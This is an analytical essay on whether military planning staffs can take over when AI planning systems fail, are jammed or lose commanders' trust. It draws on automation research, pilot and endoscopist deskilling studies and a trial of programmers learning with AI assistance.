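# Keeping human staffs able to plan when AI directs military operations

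## How staffs plan, what AI does for them, and what taking over requires

A military staff is the officers and soldiers who plan how a commander's forces will carry out a mission and update the plan once fighting starts. In recent years, American and NATO headquarters have given more of this work to AI systems, which read orders, sort intelligence, draft documents and, more recently, propose what to do. A staff that relies on such a system may have to work without it mid-campaign. Its fallback planning capacity is its ability to produce and run workable plans without the system, at the speed and volume needed.

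No one has published an experiment that removed an AI planner from a headquarters mid-campaign and measured the effects. The evidence therefore has to come from other professions that handed work to machines, and from military units that lost or gave up other systems. Judging how well it applies to a headquarters requires some knowledge of what staffs do each day.

### Seven steps at a river crossing

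Richards and Arrington argue in *The Machine Staff* (2026) that staffs exist because no commander can take in everything that bears on a decision, from the enemy's movements to the state of the supply lines. Armies therefore have separate sections to follow subjects such as the enemy, supply and artillery, and each section passes its judgement up. The US Army combines these judgements into a plan through a seven-step routine called the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) is a handbook on it for junior officers.

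Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a few thousand soldiers, to hold a river crossing, and expects the enemy there in 72 hours. Under an Army rule, the brigade staff may use a third of that time, or 24 hours, and must leave the rest to its battalions, which have their own planning and digging to do.

Work starts with *receipt of mission*. The executive officer, who runs the staff, alerts its members, has them gather maps and the division's order, and draws up a timetable. The staff then sends a warning order telling the battalions that they will defend, roughly where, and that they should start moving scouts now.

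In *mission analysis* the staff defines the problem. The handbook divides this step into eighteen parts. Officers read the division's order for the tasks it states (hold the crossing until Friday) and those it implies (someone must prepare the bridge for demolition). The intelligence section marks where vehicles could ford the river. Planners write down their assumptions, such as that the water will stay high. The commander sets out the purpose of the operation and the information that would change a decision.

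The next step is *course of action development*, in which the staff works out different ways to carry out the mission for the commander to choose from. At the river, the staff might propose either fighting forward on the far bank or letting the enemy's lead units cross and hitting them with a reserve while the water separates them from their support. Each course of action must be feasible with the time and forces available, acceptable in expected losses and risk, suited to the commander's intent, complete, and clearly different from the other. Staffs tend to develop one good option and add throwaways, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns against.

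In *course of action analysis*, or war-gaming, the staff plays each option through on the map as friendly action, enemy reaction and counteraction. Officers learn much of what they know about their own plan by seeing it fail in these games. Suppose the officer playing the enemy crosses at a ford eight kilometres upstream, and the reserve needs ninety minutes to get there. The staff now knows that scouts must watch the road to that ford and that the commander must release the reserve before the enemy arrives. It also knows that it needs a contingency plan, prepared in advance in case the brigade can no longer follow the main one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, the doctrine for all the US services, treats contingency plans as branches and sequels to campaign plans. Here, a branch would shift the defence upstream, and a sequel would cover what the brigade does after holding or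 losing the crossing.

The remaining steps go faster. In *comparison*, the staff scores the options against criteria it fixed during mission analysis. In *approval*, the commander picks one. In *orders production*, the staff turns that option into an order consisting of text in a set format, map overlays, and a synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit does and when.

Throughout the seven steps, each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own area. The estimate holds facts, assumptions, the status of friendly units, enemy activity, and conclusions. In the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2*, four exercise observers complain that sections too often report raw numbers without drawing conclusions from them. A fuel percentage is of little use to the commander at the river, who needs to know that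 there is enough fuel for one counterattack but not two.

Staffs keep planning after they publish the order. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), which covers large-scale combat operations (LSCO), describes how a division plans while it fights. One cell controls the current fight, a second refines the plan for the next one, and a third plans what comes after that, taking about two days to run the full process. An AI that stopped working mid-campaign would therefore leave several plans at different stages.

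American staffs were not especially good at planning before AI arrived. In the foreword to its 2015 handbook, the Center for Army Lessons Learned reported "a significant loss of unit ability" to run the planning process in detail, based on a decade of deployments and training-centre exercises. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, describes battalion planners as mostly young and inexperienced, and doubts that the officers meant to teach them have led the process much themselves. If a staff plans badly without its AI in 2027, the weakness may therefore predate AI, and anyone assessing the staff will have to take that into account.

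### The tools in headquarters in 2026

Three staff officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade describe a restrained use of AI in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the brigade's plans officer stood at a map and talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes, with contributions from intelligence and artillery colleagues. A transcription tool recorded the discussion, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The brigade produced three complete orders this way, in about 23 hours each.

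The staff also used an AI tool to pull tasks and deadlines from the division's order, and had a warning order out within an hour. Another tool drafted the mission analysis. The executive officer used one to generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early. But the plans officer, the operations officer and the commander built the courses of action by hand at the map.

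The drafts contained mistakes: wrong unit names, phase lines (the map lines that coordinate movement) in reversed order, control measures that did not exist, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. A travel-time error that large in the reserve's drive to the upstream ford would lose the crossing. Section chiefs caught the mistakes because they did not assume the AI's output had already been checked, which the three officers attribute to training and discipline. The account comes from the officers who ran the trial, and they had no second brigade for comparison. They also acknowledge that their unclassified tools had a working internet connection throughout.

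Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, is a much larger platform that combines sensor reports, intelligence, unit positions and logistics data in one shared picture and lets staffs build displays and workflows on top. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a first Army experiment with it in 2020 went poorly, but that it had 20,000 users in 2025 and licences in every US combatant command by early 2026. They credit it with letting 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. NATO's operational command committed to Maven in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO (2026) declared its version fully operational in the technical sense as of 22 June 2026, with clearance for the alliance's classified network. M.L.R. Smith writes in Military Strategy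 Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that some 550 people have used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre.

Not everyone has switched. The American colonel in charge of the rollout told Forces News that officers of his rank would rather stick with PowerPoint, which he regards as dangerous (*Melting the frozen middle*, 30 November 2026). While that preference lasts, it may help slightly if staffs have to fall back on older methods.

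Agent Network goes further than either. The Pentagon launched it in June 2026, and the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the department also wants them to support operational planning. How much of a plan such agents write in daily use is not public, but the technique exists. Richards and Arrington describe a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action in under a minute and outscored the human planners.

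The brigade at Fort Polk and a headquarters that picks from machine-made options are both "using AI to plan", but the brigade would be far better able to continue without it. At Fort Polk, the AI wrote up a plan that several people already had in their heads. Without the tool, the staff would spend extra hours drafting, but the plans officer could still explain why the reserve sits where it does and what would make it move. When the AI makes the plan, the officers may not know the reasons for it, because they approved the result, perhaps after careful review, without rejecting the alternatives themselves.

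The line between the two is blurry in places. A staff whose tool extracts the tasks from the division's order has read that order less closely than one that did it by hand. A few years of this could weaken the staff's skill at mission analysis, even if humans still devise every course of action. This is a guess, and the Fort Polk officers report no such effect from their one rotation.

### Three ways to lose the AI

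A headquarters can lose its AI because the system fails, because an enemy jams or cuts the link to it, or because commanders stop trusting it. What still works afterward depends largely on the cause.

In the simplest failure, the AI crashes. The staff sees this at once and still has its network, data and contact with other headquarters. A failure that is hard to notice is worse. Data from an unfamiliar theatre or a poisoned sensor feed can degrade the AI's output while every screen looks normal, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that militaries mostly lack tools to detect this automatically; some classifiers give wrong answers with high confidence. People then have to notice the failure before they can take over, and by that time units may be carrying out the faulty plan.

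If jamming cuts the satellite link a brigade uses to reach a cloud-hosted model, the brigade will probably also lose the shared map, incoming reports and advice from its division. It will still have whatever runs on machines inside the command post, short-range radio, paper, and the people in the tent. The loss may be patchy, with the link returning for ten minutes an hour, or with one brigade connected while its neighbour is not. The Fort Polk officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, compare a connection-dependent order-writing service to a supply of water or fuel. They tell units to "assume connectivity will fail" and to rehearse planning without their tools.

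When trust is withdrawn, the network and data feeds still work, but the commander will not act on what the AI proposes, perhaps after a strike on the wrong building. Or the commander may have orders from above to stop using a particular model, as in the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026. A platform such as NATO's Maven accepts several models, so a headquarters may be able to swap one out and carry on, but this does not help if the commander also doubts the underlying data. The staff also has to decide what to do about plans the distrusted system has already made, some of which are being carried out. Unlike with jamming, the commander can often choose when to stop using the system, and so can prepare the handover, the moment when people take over a task or plan that a machine has been running.

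### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation of why handovers go badly is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It looked at settings where computers ran normal operation and human operators stood by in case of trouble, mainly process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people the hard tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

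Operators who mainly monitor an automated system lack the skills they need to take over from it. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be inexperienced again. Mental skills decay too, because people retrieve knowledge readily only if they use it often. The next generation is worse off because it never acquires these skills. People build knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice mostly does not stick. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never have. A takeover also requires more skill than ordinary running, because it usually happens when something has already gone wrong.

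Taking over a plant by hand requires a mental picture of it as well as skill. This picture consists more of predictions and half-made decisions than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. Someone who has only been watching has an incomplete picture or none, so even a fully skilled operator has trouble taking over. Later writers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

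Watching more carefully helps little, and Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible. After about half an hour, people can no longer pay effective attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. They also cannot check a computer in real time when it weighs more factors than they can, and faster. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to see on what basis a person could overrule it.

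She recommended giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that isn't possible. She also recommended training in general strategies, since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault hides it until it is beyond control. Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice from breakdowns. The Fort Polk tools made enough mistakes to keep section chiefs in the habit of checking, but better tools will take that practice away.

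Bainbridge drew her argument from studies of operators and did not test it herself, and a staff's work differs from theirs. Planning is slower than controlling a boiler, so a staff that loses its AI has hours to rebuild its picture of the situation, where a plant operator may have minutes. But the staff has a much bigger picture to rebuild, and it cannot use her easiest remedy, which is to shut the process down automatically when that is simple and cheap. A brigade on a riverbank is closer to her example of an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply be stopped.

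### What a takeover needs

To take over planning from an AI, a staff needs enough planners, and they need to be practised. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that staffs which trained the process before going to the Army's training centres consistently did better there, as one would expect if the skill fades without practice. According to the U.S. Army study, a division's long-range planning cell has nine posts and the cell that plans the next fight has five. Other sections are supposed to lend planners to these cells but often don't in exercises, even in divisions with more than 580 staff. Fourteen people are few to replace a system that produces options in seconds. There will be even fewer if leaders conclude from the AI's speed that they can cut staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list that pressure among the risks to a military's resilience when the AI fails.

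They also need a current picture of the situation and of the reasons behind the plan. Running estimates supply the picture of the situation, provided that people still keep them. Richards and Arrington call keeping these estimates one of the best candidates for automation. They may be right about the labour saved, but a section that stops forming its own estimate also stops building the picture Bainbridge described. The reasons behind a plan are harder to pass on. The U.S. Army observers found that even between two human cells in one headquarters, a handover typically consists of digital files dropped in a folder. They recommend a face-to-face briefing over a map, with questions, and reckon that fifteen minutes is enough, but a staff that inherits an AI's plan after a crash has only the files and nobody to question.

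To take over, a staff needs data and tools that work without the AI, and these are becoming harder to keep. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data. If those systems are gone, a headquarters that loses Maven cannot go back to them. The Center for Army Lessons Learned tells units without a dependable network to be ready to share running estimates on paper. Bainbridge suggested something similar for control rooms, with the main readings coming over direct wiring and only the finer detail through the computer.

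People must be able to execute the plan itself. Suppose the AI defends the river by shuttling the reserve between three fords on a schedule it recalculates every few minutes. That might work better than any plan the staff would have made, but officers with a map and a radio could not keep it going for an hour. Worse, half the reserve might be on the wrong bank when the AI stops working. A brigade whose reserve waits at a central road junction is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simpler backup plan can still succeed. Keeping it there involves a performance loss, which is how much worse the understandable plan does than the AI's plan while the AI is working. Bainbridge accepted such a loss, arguing that a computer whose decisions a person must check in detail should decide by methods, and at a pace, that the person can follow, even where another method would be technically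 more efficient.

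## Pilots and flight planning under automation

A staff can take over from an AI only if its officers can still plan. Aviation provides the closest laboratory evidence on whether people keep that ability when software plans for them. Before a flight, a pilot works out the heading, ground speed, flight time and fuel use. The traditional tool is a circular slide rule called an E6-B, and software now does the same calculations. Katherine Volz and Michael Dorneich of Iowa State University tested what happens when people learn on the slide rule, switch to the software and then have to switch back.

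### The slide rule and the tablet

For *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) began by interviewing six pilots about the mental work in flight planning. The pilots identified calculation and estimation as the skills most likely to fade. They said they used the two together, making a rough estimate before letting software calculate the exact figure, so that they would notice if someone had typed in the wrong distance. A pilot who stops calculating by hand may therefore also become worse at catching such errors, because pilots learn what a plausible answer looks like by doing the sums themselves.

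Volz and Dorneich recruited 59 undergraduates who had never planned a flight, and trained them on the slide rule until they got every question right on a practice test. The students then attended five sessions, two weeks apart, and answered six questions in each. In a typical question, the wind blows from 240° at 38 knots, the course is 300° and the aircraft flies at 165 knots through the air. The student has to find the heading (about 288°) and the speed over the ground (about 143 knots).

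*An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (Volz, Yang and colleagues, 2016) gives preliminary results from a five-session experiment that 46 students completed. Everyone used a slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the middle three, one group kept using it, a second used only a tablet version that did the calculation, and a third alternated between the two.

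With the tablet, students got at least 90 percent of the answers right. When the tablet group went back to the slide rule in the last session, it averaged 37 percent, down from 77 percent in the first session. The group that had used the slide rule throughout fell from 70 to 50 percent, and the alternating group fell from 83 to 47. (The thesis gives slightly different starting averages but the same final ones.) The tablet group also found the work more demanding than at the start, and it took about ten minutes to answer the last set of questions, compared with just under seven for the slide-rule group.

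The statistical evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The difference between the tablet group's 40-point loss and the slide-rule group's 20-point loss is barely statistically significant. The three groups' final scores do not differ significantly, and the tablet group started with a higher score than the slide-rule group, so its score had more room to fall.

The pattern is clearer in each group's second attempt with the slide rule, where scores were lower after longer gaps. The slide-rule group scored 53 percent after two weeks, the alternating group 45 percent after four, and the tablet group 37 percent after eight, even though the students with tablets had been solving the same kinds of problem in the meantime, nearly always correctly. Using the tablet was clearly a poor substitute for practice with the slide rule, but the experiment cannot show whether it was any better than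 doing nothing, because no group went the full eight weeks without solving problems.

Regular slide-rule practice without correction maintained students' accuracy after the early drop but did not restore it. The slide-rule group stayed between 50 and 54 percent, although its time fell from twelve minutes in the second session to under seven in the last. Volz and Dorneich had deliberately withheld the students' results, so a student who misread the slide rule in week three could still be misreading it in week nine.

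### Airline pilots without the flight computer

Unlike the students, who had learned their skill in a single training session, the sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a study that Werfelman (2015) reported on for the Flight Safety Foundation averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Stephen Casner of NASA's Ames Research Center and three colleagues put them in a simulator and took away their automation piece by piece.

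The pilots still flew well by hand. Casner's team switched off both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which control movements to make. With both off, one of the sixteen pilots strayed from the runway's centreline on the approach to landing, two strayed from the glide path, and none missed an assigned altitude. Only two of the sixteen said they ever practised flying this way. The pilots did worse when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In this busy phase, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

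Next the team took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had once learned to do and none still practised. Fifteen of the sixteen tuned the beacon correctly, and fifteen flew to it without trouble, so they still knew how to work the old equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misplaced the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a mistake of this kind.

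Casner's team also fed the sixteen pilots false instrument readings, with the automatic warnings disabled. In all but one case the pilots said something looked wrong, but they were much worse at working out what it was. When one altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height, five pilots never checked it against the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. Only nine pilots correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When every airspeed reading was wrong, fifteen flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off four times or more.

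Throughout the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner's team concluded that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing, and may lose them if they don't. That would fit Bainbridge's account of the operator who only watches. But a correlation among sixteen pilots could also mean that less attentive pilots navigate worse regardless of how they use the computer.

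A larger weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so the study does not measure a decline. Skill decay probably explains the navigation results, because all sixteen pilots reported considerable early training in navigation. The cause is less clear for diagnosis. Casner told Inside Science that "we're not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting", which suggests that some pilots never learned the skill. Hansman, an outside expert quoted in the same article, considered sixteen a reasonable number given what realistic simulator studies cost.

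### Which side planning falls on

Staff planning has much more in common with the tasks these pilots found hard. A pilot holding a glide path sees the result of every movement within a second or so, and has made the same corrections thousands of times. An officer planning the defence of the river crossing gets no such feedback, and has to know where the reserve is, compare its position with the timetable, work out what must happen next and notice the one report that does not fit.

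The pilots who read out an altitude and then flew past it also show how a staff's planning might decline. They remembered the procedure but lost track of the flight. A staff could likewise produce an order in the right format, with a complete synchronization matrix, after its officers had stopped checking whether the reserve could reach the ford in time. An inspector who looked only at the documents would miss the problem.

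*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 airline-type pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had not flown the aircraft for six to twelve months, and eight had not flown it for one to two years. Skill at collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed to fade more than skill at predicting, planning and communicating. If that holds for staffs, officers might still be able to devise a course of action long after they had become slow at assembling the information it depends on. The skill of keeping running estimates would then need more protection than the skill of devising options.

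Lubold and colleagues had only eight pilots in each group and relied largely on coding what the pilots said aloud, so their ranking of skills is tentative. The pilots who were not current had also stopped flying altogether, whereas staff who use AI still work every day. Absence did not explain every problem, since half of the pilots, including some who were current, had difficulty programming a holding pattern. Two other findings suggest that skill loss is hard to manage informally. Knowledge of how the automated systems work and interact was among the things that faded most, and what pilots believed they had done sometimes differed from what they did. Commanders should therefore be wary of judging whether their staff can still plan just by asking them.

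### How fast unpractised skills fade

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, the standard summary of older research, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 178 results from studies that trained people in a task, left them without practice for a time and tested them again. To compare different tasks, they divided the change in average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. By convention, a change of 0.8 is large. A loss of 1.0 means the average person now performs worse than about 84 percent of people did just after training.

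| Time without practice | Average change, in standard deviations | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | about 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

The table supports the rough conclusion that people can lose a great deal of a newly learned skill within days or weeks. Its figures can't be used to calculate a forgetting rate, because each row contains different studies of different tasks, most of them in laboratories, and half of all the results come from gaps of a week or less. For the same reason, the apparent improvement between the second week and the third month does not mean that people recover a skill over that time.

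Across all time gaps, Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones, which include problem solving and decision making. This agrees with the contrast among Casner's pilots. People also lost more on open-ended tasks such as problem solving than on fixed sequences such as preflight checks (1.04 compared with 0.71), although the researchers had expected the reverse. Both results suggest that planning is among the skills that fade faster. But these averages combine studies with different time gaps, so part of each difference may come from how long the researchers waited to retest people.

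*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a later and much larger review, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports and treated time as continuous instead of sorting it into bins. When people did not use a skill, their accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations each month and their speed by 0.06. They lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen.

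The six-and-a-half-month figure does not carry over directly to staffs, because the review covers only skills that involve physical movement. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation that set out a closely related analysis, excludes even reciting a procedure aloud, because someone may be able to describe a task without being able to do it. Devising a course of action would be excluded too. If cognitive skills fade faster, as they did in the 1998 review, planners would reach the halfway point sooner.

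Skill loss also depends on how well people learned the skill, and the evidence on this favours experienced officers. Volz's tablet group lost 1.69 standard deviations in eight weeks, far more than is typical for a gap of that length in the 1998 review. This is most likely because one training session, even one that ended in a perfect practice score, had not fixed the skill very firmly. A colonel who planned by hand for fifteen years should lose the ability much more slowly than these students did. A lieutenant who went through the seven steps a few times at school and then joined a staff with an AI is closer to the students' position.

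### What regulators did

Aviation authorities have long limited how long pilots may go without practice, and they allow less time for more mentally demanding flying. An American private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in good visibility, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

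These rules count recent flights with little regard to how much of each flight a computer handled. A 747 pilot can meet the 90-day requirement while leaving the navigation to the flight management computer every time, as Casner's sixteen pilots evidently did. A rule requiring army staffs to complete a certain number of planning exercises a year would have the same gap if the AI wrote the plans.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied mainly on advice to encourage practice without automation. In January 2013 it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Hand flying is the skill that the pilots in Casner's later study had kept. In 2022 the FAA published broader guidance on "flightpath management", which covers planning and checking the aircraft's path as well as controlling it. Neither document requires airlines to have crews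 navigate without the computer for a set number of hours. The agency also paid for the study by Lubold and colleagues, who wrote that it was still unclear which thinking skills in airline flying are most likely to fade.

Casner's team proposed that pilots practice the thinking tasks more, on real flights or in simulators. They also suggested teaching pilots to monitor the automation more actively, though like Bainbridge they doubted that people could keep it up.

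### From a flight plan to a campaign plan

Unlike a flight plan, which has one author and an answer anyone can check, a plan for holding a river crossing has dozens of authors and no correct answer to check it against. Each of these differences affects how much we can learn about military staffs from the pilot studies.

Some staff work has checkable answers, and the flight-planning experiment applies to it almost directly. The time the reserve needs to reach the upstream ford depends on distance and speed, like an aircraft's time en route. Working out whether there is fuel for one counterattack or two takes the same calculation that Volz's students did for an aircraft. To catch an AI's wrong travel times, as the section chiefs did at Fort Polk, officers need a sense of how long the drive should take. Volz's pilots said that this kind of estimate comes from doing the calculation oneself. A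 staff that has lost this skill may be unable to correct the AI's mistakes while it is running, well before anyone has to replace it.

None of these experiments tested a problem like deciding whether to fight forward or let the enemy's lead units cross, which has no right answer. A given loss of skill could do less damage there, because a second-best defence may still hold the river, whereas a heading that is ten degrees out is wrong. But the loss is also harder to see. A staff whose plans are slowly getting worse has no score like the one Volz used to measure her students' decline. Its officers are much like her slide-rule group, who practised without learning whether they were right. War-gaming against a capable opponent provides some of the missing correction, which is a reason to keep doing it by hand even where the AI can do it faster.

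A staff is probably more robust than a lone pilot because several people write the plan. If the plans officer has forgotten how to time a counterattack, the artillery chief may remember. In Casner's study, the second pilot worked for the experimenters and deliberately offered no advice, so a real crew would presumably have caught some of the errors. But a staff also has to combine its sections' judgements into one plan, which is a skill in itself. Volz's students worked alone, so their results don't show how quickly a group forgets how to plan together. Staffs also change members constantly. An officer who last planned by hand three years ago may have lost only some of the skill, but the staff loses the rest when that officer is posted elsewhere.

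The conditions in which officers take over from the AI may matter too. In the 1998 review, people's performance fell by 0.94 standard deviations when researchers retested them in the same conditions as their training, and by 2.07 when the conditions were different. The second figure comes from only four results, so its size means little. Still, officers who learned to plan in a classroom will face very different conditions when they must plan in a command post under jamming, with half of the AI's plan already in motion.

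## Endoscopists, programmers and Go players working with AI

The tablets and flight computers in the aviation studies did calculations, but an AI in a headquarters also makes judgements, such as which report matters or where the reserve should wait. Some other professions already work with machines that make judgements, and the effects on people's own skills have been mixed. Polish doctors found fewer precancerous growths by themselves after AI began to help with some of their examinations, and programmers learned less about a new tool when an AI helped them use it. But professional Go players began making better decisions in games played without AI after machines had surpassed them.

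### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI detection software analyses the camera's video and marks anything on the screen that resembles a growth.

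Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

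Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. All nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

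This is hard to explain by lack of practice. After the software arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, and the number of unaided examinations in the study fell by less than a fifth. Three months of slightly less practice should not erode skills built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. They point to an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. If they are right, a staff that alternates between planning with and without AI could plan carelessly without it, even though its officers still know how to plan.

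The drop may also have little to do with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors might search less thoroughly, and the team had no data on how long they spent looking. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but for over a third of the patients nobody had recorded why they were being examined.

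Two other details are reasons for caution. The centres that started with the highest rates fell the most, as one would expect if they had happened to do unusually well that autumn. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison groups. It seems at least as likely that the workload or the new patients lowered both the aided and unaided rates.

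Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder interpretation in a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggested that doctors with a reliable detector may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden stretches of bowel, and that this shift becomes dangerous only if the hospital lets their unaided skill lapse. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. Sánchez's October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, still classes the result as a signal from a single study open to confounding.

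### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, a measure that requires no laboratory analysis.

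| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. That range includes a modest loss, but not one as large as the 31 percent fall in odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated, although the two teams counted different things.

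Both results could be right. The Polish doctors, whose unaided work got worse, were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a staff would plan worst just after losing its AI and improve over the following days or weeks. That improvement would be of little help to a brigade with 72 hours until the enemy arrives.

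The Norwegian figures are less reassuring about beginners than they look. On average, the less experienced doctors did their last set of examinations about seventeen months after their first. They might have improved over that time without AI, and the study had no comparison group to show by how much. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

A Japanese study came closer to the Polish conditions. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, they found no decline in detection in the examinations without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates got better at working unaided, and the others showed no change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed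 the result but noted that the team included developers of the software.

A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the Japanese data, doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. This is unproven, but it is a reason to be wary of judging a staff by how many courses of action it produces.

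Overall, the colonoscopy studies give only weak evidence that experienced people lose a skill when they use AI for part of their work, perhaps partly because experienced people ignore it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed thirteen Canadian endoscopists who had used detection software. Those early in their careers relied on it most and often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using it. Colonels who keep using PowerPoint instead of AI may be unintentionally protecting their skills in the same way, but their lieutenants are less likely to do so.

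### Programmers who never learned the tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how AI affects people learning a new skill, using a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete, correct solution on request. All were told to work as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a fourteen-question quiz without AI.

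Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the programmers with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not a significant difference. All of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers working without it did not.

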